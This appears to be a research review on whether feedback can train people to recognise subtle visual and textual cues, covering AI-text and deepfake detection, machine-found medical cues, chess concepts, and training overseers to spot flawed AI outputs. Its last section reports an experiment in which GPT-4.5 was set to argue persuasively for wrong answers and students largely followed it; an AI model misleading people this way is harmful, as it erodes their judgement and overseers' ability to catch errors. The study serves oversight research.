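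### Chick sexing and mammography compared

Chick sexing gives learners far better feedback than screening mammography does, particularly during training.

| | Chick sexing | Screening mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An expert checks a trainee's birds during practice. Customers notice a male among the hens only about a month later. | Biopsy results usually follow a recall within weeks. A missed cancer may take a year or more to appear. |
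| Completeness | An expert can check every practice bird. At work, sexers rarely hear about females they threw out as males. | Radiologists hear about most recalled women but few missed cancers. |
| Accuracy of the answers | A good teacher is right about 99% of the time, and dissection can settle doubtful cases. | Biopsies identify invasive cancer reliably but borderline changes much less so. A "normal" label needs years of follow-up. |
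| Stability | The bead's many forms stay much the same from one year to the next. | New imaging equipment changes how breast tissue looks. |

Chick sexers also see what they are looking for far more often than radiologists do. A radiologist who reads 8,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 40 cancers, while a sexer who sorts 1,000 chicks an hour, half of them male, will see 40 males in less than five minutes.

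A test set can make up for much of this by gathering hundreds of cancers in one place and giving the answers at once. But it can't easily keep up with new equipment, because if the normal images need two years of follow-up, they will be at least two years old even in a new test set.

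## Can feedback teach people to tell machine-made text and images from human ones?

Feedback can teach people to tell machine-made text from human writing, at least within one session and for one language model. For images, showing people what to look for has worked better than feedback, but the only direct test of feedback alone gave learners just ten pictures to practise on.

The task suits feedback well because someone who has a program write a paragraph knows where it came from. The label is therefore certain, takes almost no work to obtain and can reach the learner at once. A screening radiologist may wait years to learn with similar certainty whether a reading was correct.

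### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

The nearest parallel to training by feedback alone is an experiment by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They took Czech texts of many kinds, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to continue the first 500 words of each in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation with about 100 words of the original continuation.

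The 254 participants were native Czech speakers, mostly young graduates. Each saw 17 scored pairs of texts and said which text in each pair was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen group learned the correct answer after each pair, while the others learned their score only at the end. Neither group received any suggestions about which cues to look for.

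People who got feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Accuracy at telling apart the two items in a pair is equivalent to the AUC, so these figures correspond to AUCs of 0.65 and 0.55, or d′ values of about 0.55 and 0.2. The averages include the early pairs, before anyone had learned much. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% from each pair to the next, which would raise a typical person's accuracy from roughly 55% on the first pair to 75% on the last. Without feedback, the odds did not change significantly.

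That is very fast compared with Hegdé's beginners, who needed an average of 1,190 mammograms to learn to recognise visible cancers. The Czech readers probably had less to learn, because much of their trouble came from a false belief. They tended to assume that a person had written whichever text was easier to read, but about 70% of the time they found the machine's text easier. They also expected AI to write like an official document. Without feedback, they did well when the machine's text fit these expectations and badly when it didn't. Feedback weakened the first belief and largely removed the influence of the second.

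Several people in the group without feedback were wrong much more often than guessing would explain. They could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but had swapped the labels. A few corrections can fix that without changing what a person perceives, so part of the gain from feedback may not be perceptual learning.

Average confidence was almost identical in the two groups, but people without feedback made the most errors when they felt surest, probably because of the same false belief. When they gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time. They presumably judged smooth, readable texts to be human quickly and confidently, when most of those texts were machine-made. People who got feedback did far better when they gave the highest rating. Feedback therefore removed the harmful link between confidence and error, but confidence across the whole scale still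 did not significantly predict accuracy.

Milička and colleagues did not retest participants later, and all the machine texts came from one model, GPT-4o. They set it to choose its most probable next word every time, which tends to make a model repeat itself. In their published example, the machine's narrator, a mushroom expert, produces a long string of sentences beginning "I love". A learner could score well by watching for such repetition, but that might help less with a chatbot on its usual settings.

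### What frequent users had picked up

Some people can already tell AI text from human text almost perfectly. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to distinguish articles in American newspapers and magazines from AI articles with the same titles. The freelancers received no feedback or instruction.

On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of roughly 0.1. The other five, who regularly used the models for editing, copywriting or creative writing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. These five then judged 240 more articles. They looked for different things, so voting made them much more accurate. Individually they were right about 91%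 of the time, with a range from 79% to 96%, but their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

The five editors had presumably learned from their own work. An editor who repairs a chatbot's draft has to read closely to find what is wrong with it, and already knows which sentences the chatbot wrote, so the draft provides labelled examples. This may also explain why Milička and colleagues found that frequent users of AI did no better than others. They asked only how often people used language models, and someone who mostly asks a chatbot questions has little reason to study its prose. But five people are a small sample, and professional editors may have been unusually sharp readers before they used a chatbot. The editors also had whole articles to judge, while the Czech participants had only 100 words.

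These readers wrote a paragraph of reasons for each verdict, unlike the chick sexers who couldn't explain theirs. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36%, including "not only … but also" and lists of three. They also noticed faultless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every expert talked the same way. One reader spotted that AI articles kept introducing people called Emily or Sarah. At least one of those names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Claude, Anthropic's model. The inexperienced readers got the cues backwards, treating any fancy word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human.

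It isn't clear whether the experts relied on these cues. Russell and colleagues collected the cues into a guidebook and told o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, to write articles that avoided them. The experts' majority verdict was still right on all 60 articles in that batch. Many of the listed signs remained in the model's articles, so the result doesn't show that the experts had other cues they couldn't name. Giving the guidebook to novices, as Biederman and Shiffrar gave novices a page about sexing chicks, would have been more informative, but the researchers tried it only on language models. An older experiment that Milička and colleagues describe suggests that a list alone might not be enough. Participants got brief instruction on spotting AI text in one of three forms, and only the form built around examples produced a significant improvement.

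### A middle tooth

Experiments with images have mostly combined feedback with instruction. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people, including 283 super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on tests of recognising and matching faces. The artificial faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce more realistic faces by competing against another that tries to tell them from real ones.

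The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six artificial faces with the errors pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then did ten practice trials with feedback, for which the researchers had set aside 20 faces, and looked at the errors again. Separate groups took the test with and without this training. The table gives each group's average d′.

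| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers, one face at a time | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, one face at a time | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary observers, choosing between two faces | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Super-recognisers, choosing between two faces | 0.18 | 0.58 |

A negative d′ means that untrained observers called real faces artificial more often than they did artificial ones. Like the Czech readers, they saw a difference but misinterpreted it. A likely reason, cited by Gray and colleagues, is that networks of this kind produce faces close to the average, which look familiar and therefore real. Training removed this consistent error in ordinary observers but only brought them up to chance.

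Super-recognisers gained about as much from training as ordinary observers did, but they started from a higher level and were right about 64% of the time afterwards. Gray and colleagues infer that they had been using something other than the middle teeth to judge the faces, because a lesson on that cue should have helped them less if they already used it. The experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed, because everyone who got it also got the instruction.

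Two earlier studies of artificial faces seem to disagree about whether training works, although the gaps they measured were similar in size. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) combined instruction about errors with feedback after every face, and accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. Sergi Bray and colleagues (2023) gave people either written advice or labelled examples, without feedback, and found no significant effect. Gray and colleagues report that the trained groups in the second study scored around 60% and the untrained group 51%, a gap almost as large as Nightingale and Farid's gain. The second study may have been too imprecise to confirm an effect of that size. Neither result is impressive in practice, since even Nightingale and Farid's trained participants stayed close to chance.

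### Ten guesses against five hints

One experiment did compare feedback alone with cue instruction. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons, then repeated the whole experiment with 600 more. Three of the lessons matter most here:

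- The feedback lesson showed five real and five AI-generated images, and told people after each guess whether they were right.
- The written lesson gave five hints about common errors, such as merged fingers, unreadable text and impossible shadows.
- The illustrated lesson gave the same hints, each with an AI-generated picture and a sentence pointing out the error.

Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them AI-generated, and another 15 two weeks later. In the table, d′ is calculated from each group's average rates on the first test.

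| | AI images caught | Real images called fake | Approximate d′ | AI images caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main study** | | | | |
| No lesson | 61% | 16% | 1.3 | 64% |
| Feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.3 | 64% |
| Written hints | 69% | 17% | 1.4 | 68% |
| Illustrated hints | 74% | 20% | 1.5 | 68% |
| **Repeat study** | | | | |
| No lesson | 68% | 17% | 1.4 | 69% |
| Feedback | 69% | 15% | 1.5 | 75% |
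| Written hints | 80% | 22% | 1.6 | 76% |
| Illustrated hints | 81% | 17% | 1.8 | 78% |

Feedback made no detectable difference on the first test in either study, while both kinds of hints helped people catch more AI images, partly by making them readier to say "fake". In the main study, illustrated hints raised the share of AI images caught by 13 percentage points but raised d′ by only about 0.2. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their hints did not make people more suspicious of real images, but their statistical tests of this were inconclusive. The repeat study is more reassuring about the illustrated hints, because people caught many more AI images with no rise in false alarms.

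This is good evidence for cue instruction with pictures, but poor evidence against feedback. Each of the five AI images in the feedback lesson illustrated a different kind of error, so learners saw each kind only once. A learner told that a picture was fake could not tell whether the error was in the hands, the shadows or the lettering. The Czech readers improved over 17 pairs, but they could do so by dropping a belief, whereas someone who has never noticed shadows has to discover that they are a cue. Geissler and colleagues themselves suggest that ten trials may have been too few.

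### Half an hour with an expert

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (June 2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested how well 32 US government intelligence analysts could spot fake images. Without training, the analysts did about as well as members of the public had done on a larger set that included the same images.

Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online lecture, and judged another 40. In the lecture, an expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out faults in anatomy, texture, objects, physics and cultural detail. The real images had blemishes such as compression marks, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as proof of AI. The analysts got no feedback on their test answers.

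Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, and that most of the improvement came from real images. Their table suggests a smaller gain with a different pattern. One group of analysts saw image set A before the lecture and set B after it, while the other group saw them in the opposite order. Accuracy rose by about 1 point in one group and 10 in the other. Averaging these gains cancels out any difference in difficulty between the sets and gives about 5.5 points. The published 9 points is the gap between the two groups' gains. Since both groups attended the lecture, that gap mostly reflects one set being harder than the other.

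The same calculation gives a rise in accuracy of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 points on real ones. The researchers' breakdown by experience in digital forensics also fits the lower estimate, with gains of 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points in three groups of similar size. Their calculation of d′ avoids the problem because it averages the two orders. It shows a rise of 0.36, from roughly 1.1 to 1.5, which chance would rarely produce. The lecture therefore improved the analysts' judgement, somewhat more than the illustrated hints did in Geissler and colleagues' main study and about as much as in their repeat.

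The analysts' comments also became more specific. Before the lecture they wrote things like "something looks off", and afterwards "doors don't open unto empty space".

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend so much on how the images were chosen. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 untrained visitors to a website averaged only 54%, far below the analysts' starting level. Pavão made the images with the image generator Midjourney v7, running each prompt several times and keeping the most realistic result. Visitors' accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. People who share fakes presumably choose convincing ones too, so a lesson on visible errors may help least with the most important images.

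### When the generator changes

The most serious objection to training people on cues to AI-made content is that each cue lasts only as long as the software that produces it. Chick sexers don't have this problem, because the bead in a chick's vent looks much the same every year. Wartime instructors had a similar problem when the Army Air Forces changed its list of planes, though the old planes kept their shape.

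Russell and colleagues were able to test their experts on a new model because OpenAI released o1 during the study. Four of the five experts still caught at least 90% of the articles by o1-pro. The fifth had caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in earlier batches, but caught only 17% of these, and then none of the articles written to avoid the guidebook's cues. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Another expert, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in the same batch. That reader had never used Claude and didn't know which words it used often.

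Neither reader knew anything had gone wrong, because nobody told them their results. Feedback might have corrected both quickly, as it did for the Czech readers with the wrong idea about readability. A trainer can also produce labelled examples as soon as a new model appears, without waiting for someone to identify the patterns in its output. Nobody has tested whether people can keep up with new models this way.

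The evidence is mixed on whether faces from newer generators are harder to detect. Gray and colleagues note that super-recognisers in an earlier study beat chance on StyleGAN2 faces, while their own untrained super-recognisers could not beat chance on StyleGAN3 faces. But Kamali and colleagues cite another experiment in which the StyleGAN3 faces had the more obvious errors. Training may stop working once the obvious errors are gone. Gray and colleagues describe two studies of passport photos that blend two people's faces. People learned to spot the blends when the hair and jawlines were blurred, but not when researchers had removed those faults and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

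None of these experiments trained people on one generator and tested them on a later one. Geissler and colleagues came closest, taking most of their example pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and including images from Midjourney and other sources in the test. The hints apparently carried over between programs of about the same age.

Few researchers have checked whether the skill lasts, even when the software stays the same. Two weeks after training, the group given illustrated hints had seen its lead over the control group shrink from 13 points to 5 in the main study, which was no longer significant. In the repeat study, its lead was still significant at almost 9 points. The feedback group was 6 points ahead of the control group after two weeks, but chance could explain that. Gray and colleagues cite one other study of artificial faces in which the benefit lasted at least 20 days. Gains from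 right-or-wrong feedback on medical images have also tended to fade.

AI-written text still contains cues to learn, though a newer model might in principle leave none. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (December 2026) reported testing software on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only the text and a simple prompt, caught 97% of the documents written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The detectors were only slightly less accurate on stories that couldn't have been in their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

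Text from current models therefore still contains reliable clues, which meets one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from feedback. But Desai and colleagues tested programs trained on vastly more text than any person has read, and some clues these programs use may be too faint or complicated for a human reader. The written explanations the programs produce largely match earlier findings about AI writing, so people could plausibly use some of the same clues. A fairly inexpensive experiment like the Czech one, using text from a 2026 model, would settle whether they can.

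The trainer would also have to decide what counts as machine-made. Labels are certain only when a person or a program did all the work. In one collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words, yet the result was labeled AI prose. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A learner whose feedback came from the collection's labels would often be told that almost entirely human writing was AI.

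### Machine-made does not mean wrong

Recognizing that a machine wrote a report doesn't tell a reader whether the report is correct. The experiments with text hardly examined accuracy. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its continuations didn't need to be factually correct as long as the style fitted. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important cue for their readers. Machine text was recognizable mostly by its perfect grammar, tidy structure and frequent use of certain words, none of which a wrong date or a misplaced decimal point would change.

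A person who checks an AI system's work already knows that a machine produced it, and the sound outputs have the same stylistic features as the flawed ones. Someone with a d′ of 3.3 for telling AI articles from human ones could have a d′ of 0 for telling correct AI articles from incorrect ones. Training people to detect machine-made text might do harm if it taught them to object to a phrase instead of checking a figure.

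The two skills overlap more for images. One of Geissler and colleagues' example pictures shows a saucer floating beneath a cup, which is both a mistake and a sign that the picture is artificial. Glossy skin, by contrast, is only a sign of origin. Text also has a few cues that indicate both origin and error. One of Russell and colleagues' readers complained that every expert in an article spoke the same way, which is a symptom of invented quotations, and those are errors as well as signs of AI. Practice in spotting errors like these might carry over to checking AI work for mistakes, but these experiments scored people only on whether they identified the source.

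## Can experts learn visual cues that a machine found first?

Experts can learn some cues that a machine found first, but in the best-studied case their accuracy rose only from chance to about two in three. That case began in 2018, when Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists, who routinely examine such photographs, couldn't tell men's from women's.

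Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to find out a patient's sex, but sex is convenient for testing whether people can learn a visual cue that a machine found first, because most medical image collections record it and specialists aren't already skilled at judging it from retinal photographs.

Poplin and colleagues published heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network's answers. The maps often highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Such maps don't show whether men's and women's optic discs differ in size, brightness or shape, so an eye specialist can't learn much from them.

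### From 14 hypotheses to five

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used the network's behaviour to generate ideas they could test. They trained their own network to identify sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, leaving out diseased eyes in case some diseases were more common in one sex. On new photographs from two collections, its AUC was 0.73 and 0.66. A second network, trained with the sex labels shuffled at random, did no better than chance.

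They then looked at two kinds of picture. Heat maps again highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. The others were photographs altered until the network rated them as more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these impressions the researchers listed 14 differences they could measure, such as more vessel branches or a larger optic disc in men.

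Nine of the 14 held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again in another 400. The second test matters because 14 false hypotheses would produce a false success fairly often in one test, but rarely one that passed both. It also showed that the first test had exaggerated the differences:

| Difference found in men's eyes | Size in first test | Size in second test |
|---|---|---|
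| More points where vessels branch | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessels in the upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Each size is the gap between the average man and the average woman, divided by the spread among people of the same sex, so it can be read as the d′ of someone who measured that feature perfectly and used nothing else. All five sizes are small. In the second test, men's eyes averaged 349 branching points and women's 333, but eyes from people of the same sex commonly differed by 50 or more.

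The five cues also overlap, since vessels with more branches will have more branching points and usually more length. The 500 test photographs came from only 367 people, so some people contributed photographs of both eyes. The statistical tests treated the two eyes as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then taught the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone first tried to pick the man's eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs, which showed one man's eye and one woman's. They then watched a presentation that described and illustrated the cues, and practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each choice. This training took about 15 minutes. Finally, they judged 100 pairs without feedback.

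The ophthalmologists rose from 51.6% correct to 65.9%, and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%. The paper reports the ophthalmologists' improvement as "d = 2.63". Unlike d′, this d is the average gain (14.3 percentage points) divided by the typical spread of scores between people (5.4 points). It is large because the participants all had similar scores. They were still not good at the task after training, with a d′ of about 0.6.

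Accuracy on pairs can again be read as an AUC, which allows a rough comparison of people and networks, though they judged different images:

| | Correct choices, or AUC | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 52% | 0.1 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 66% | 0.6 |
| Non-experts after training | 66% | 0.6 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 0.97 | 2.7 |

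Delavari and colleagues consider their participants on a par with their network, and suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from it. But similar scores don't show that people and the network used the same features. Someone who measured all five features perfectly and combined them ideally would choose correctly about 65% of the time if the features were independent. The features overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. Participants scored 66%, even though people can't count 349 branching points at a glance. They may have learned something beyond the five features from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have differed more than the average man and woman do.

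The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the feedback, because everyone received both. Participants were more accurate during practice (74% for the ophthalmologists and 80% for the others) than in the test that followed, perhaps because the practice pairs were easier.

The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with that of the novices who learned to sex pictures of chicks from a page of instructions, and suggest that finding the cue is harder than learning to use it.

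### The same task with a weaker cue

An earlier attempt to teach the same distinction went much worse. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a network that identified a person's sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs. To find out which parts of a photograph the network used, they covered one small area at a time with a grey square and recorded how its answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc usually changed the answer most. After looking through hundreds of correctly classified photographs, they noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels tended to differ between the sexes.

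They built an online quiz with a tutorial on cues such as this angle, 50 practice photographs with immediate feedback, and 50 test photographs without it. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, slightly better than guessing, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

The format explains part of the difference from the later study. Quiz participants saw one eye at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Shown one eye at a time, the ophthalmologists trained by Delavari and colleagues (d′ of 0.6) would have scored about 61%. The cues may explain the rest, since the later study taught only differences that had passed two tests on new images.

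Dieck and colleagues note that the top performers reached around 70%. With 210 people and only 50 test photographs each, a few people would score that high by luck even if everyone had the same modest ability. Pooling everyone's answers raised accuracy only to 58%. If people had been applying a good cue inconsistently, pooling should have helped much more.

### Grandmasters and ideas without names

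Both retina studies depended on someone putting the cue into words. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford tried to teach chess players ideas that nobody had named. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. Strong chess players also rely on recognising patterns, though chess positions are not medical images.

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took the continuation it rated best in a position and several it rated worse. They searched its network's activity for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger along the best line, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept, and used other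 positions where it separated the good line from the bad ones as examples.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless, and the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can it be taught?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the example positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
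- **Is it new?** They compared how well each pattern could be rebuilt from positions in AlphaZero's games and from positions in human grandmasters' games. They kept only patterns that AlphaZero's games explained better, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both steps. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Afterwards they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

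| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

This is close to training by feedback alone, because the players chose a move and later saw the right one. But they also saw how the game would continue, which often lets a grandmaster work out why a move is good.

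In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the puzzles had in common, but warn that their description may not capture it fully.

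All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, concept examples worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have learned only to expect a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and don't show whether anyone won more games.

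The published statistics also overstate the certainty of the result. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but results that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Chance would then produce a gain this large at least about 2% of the time. This is still decent evidence of some improvement, but it comes from very few puzzles.

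### Changing one picture into the other

A newer method shows learners two versions of the same image instead of describing the difference in words. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to change a picture just enough to move it from one category to another. Their program converts each picture into a long list of numbers and averages the lists in each category. It then shifts a picture's numbers by the difference between the two averages and generates a new version from the result. It reuses information from the original to keep everything else the same. Flipping between the original and the new version makes the difference stand out.

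The program turned pictures of monarch butterflies into viceroys by adding a black line across the wing, a line that entomologists already use to tell the species apart. It was more informative on two types of simulated black hole, called MAD and SANE, because astronomers had no agreed visual signs for distinguishing them. The altered pictures suggested that SANE images have more uniform wisps and a less prominent bright ring than MAD images. The labels for the black hole images are certain because the researchers know which simulation produced each one.

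People who trained with these pairs told the categories apart significantly better than people who trained with ordinary, unpaired images. The butterfly and black hole tests each had three groups of only ten people, according to a review of the paper reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review. But this experiment had comparison groups, which the retina and chess studies lacked. Its result also suggests that image generators could be used in medical training to show learners a healthy retina developing the signs of a disease. Chiquier and colleagues made such pictures for drusen, deposits that produce small bumps in a scan of the retina.

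### Tumour cells touching fat

The most useful machine-found cue so far comes from research on colorectal cancer. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a network trained to predict patients' survival from microscope slides of their tumours. The researchers grouped areas of tissue by appearance and compared the groups' risk scores. The highest-scoring group showed tumour next to fat, which they named the tumour-adipose feature.

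The feature was visually distinct, so it was much easier to teach than a slight excess of branching points. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that pathologists have since learned to recognise and score it, and that their scores also helped to predict survival.

Other pathologists had meanwhile found almost the same feature without a machine. They had described places where tumour cells touch fat cells, with no supporting tissue in between, and had linked them to a worse outlook. The 2024 comparison found striking similarities between the two features. This agreement makes it unlikely that the network was relying on an accident of how its slides were prepared. Because some people found the cue on their own, the network may have saved time more than it revealed something people could not have found.

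*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 pooled analysis of the available studies, concludes that this contact predicts a worse outcome and that trained pathologists can assess it on routine slides without extra stains. They score it as present or absent. This is quick and consistent but loses some information, because for the machine-derived feature, extensive contact carried a higher risk than a small patch. All the pooled studies used past cases, so they can't show that scoring the feature improves treatment.

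Pathologists may already know much of what such networks respond to. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined over 4,000 patients with risk scores from networks. High scores were associated with signs that pathologists already use, such as poorly organised tumour tissue and spread to the lymph nodes, as well as with contact between tumour and fat. But *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found that some machine-derived features still predicted spread to the lymph nodes after adjustment for the known risk factors. Those features would be natural candidates to teach next.

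### Artefacts, misleading maps and faint cues

A network can score well by using a cue unrelated to the subject. Dieck and colleagues report that some ophthalmologists wondered, not entirely seriously, whether Poplin and colleagues' network was detecting traces of mascara or eyelashes. Poplin and colleagues hadn't released the network, so outsiders couldn't check. Teaching people an artefact would be worse than teaching them nothing, because they would use it in hospitals where it doesn't apply.

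Measuring the suspected feature in new images only partly rules this out. Delavari and colleagues, for example, had no record of ethnicity for their photographs. If the men and women in their collection differed in ethnic background, the darker ring around men's optic discs might partly reflect that.

A plausible explanation of what a network responds to can also create a false sense of understanding, as Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI*. In the retina study, the heat maps highlighted the optic disc and the altered photographs seemed to show a more prominent disc in men. Yet the hypotheses about the disc's size, brightness and sharpness all failed, and only the one about the darkness of the surrounding ring held up.

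Dieck and colleagues tested one idea more directly. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might create a recognisable pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they can't have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so it evidently didn't need it.

In the follow-up to the 2023 retina study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell the sex of patients whose diabetes had damaged their eyes. The heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. This might mean that the disease affects the sexes differently, which would matter for treatment. But the researchers didn't test this idea or train anyone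 to use it, and they say the maps don't identify the features involved.

Even a real cue may be too faint or too spread out for people to use. The retinal differences taught so far explain only a small part of the performance of Poplin and colleagues' network. Some of the gap may come from the choice of network used to find the cues. Delavari and colleagues drew their ideas from a network trained on a few thousand images, while one trained on about 174,000 had an AUC of 0.93. Nobody has yet taught people cues taken from a network that strong. The remaining signal might consist of a few features that people could learn, or of thousands of tiny differences that no one could add up by eye.

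Research on chess suggests that stronger play can come with concepts less familiar to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that drive its best play. Unfamiliar concepts can still be teachable, since Schut and colleagues took the ones they taught from the later layers of AlphaZero. But they first discarded more than 97% of their candidates as unsuitable for teaching even to another version of the same program.

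## Could overseers be trained by feedback to spot flawed AI outputs?

Feedback might train overseers to spot some kinds of flawed AI output, but few experiments have come close to testing this. In the closest one, feedback taught people how far to trust an AI assistant, but there was no sign that it helped them tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

The training would resemble the sessions in which Hegdé's beginners learned to read mammograms. Suppose a software company has 2,000 pieces of AI-written code and knows from later testing which ones are faulty. An overseer reads one, rates how suspicious it looks, and learns at once whether it was faulty. After several hundred examples, the overseer judges new code without feedback, and the trainer compares the overseer's d′ with that of people who practised without learning the answers. The training could also use summaries,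 answers to questions or research reports, as long as someone had established which ones were flawed. With luck, the overseer would learn to recognise suspicious work in less time than a full check takes.

People can spot some flawed AI outputs before any training. In a study by Dong and colleagues, 12 raters checked an AI judge's scores. They rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, for a d′ of about 1.1. But this had little effect on their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a sound score.

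### Learning whom to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the proposal. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

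In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer to a question the student had been unsure of. Students adopted the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They had evidently noticed its record, but they adopted its answer 82% of the time when that answer was wrong and 76% when it was right. As a test of error detection, this gives a d′ of about −0.2, not significantly different from chance.

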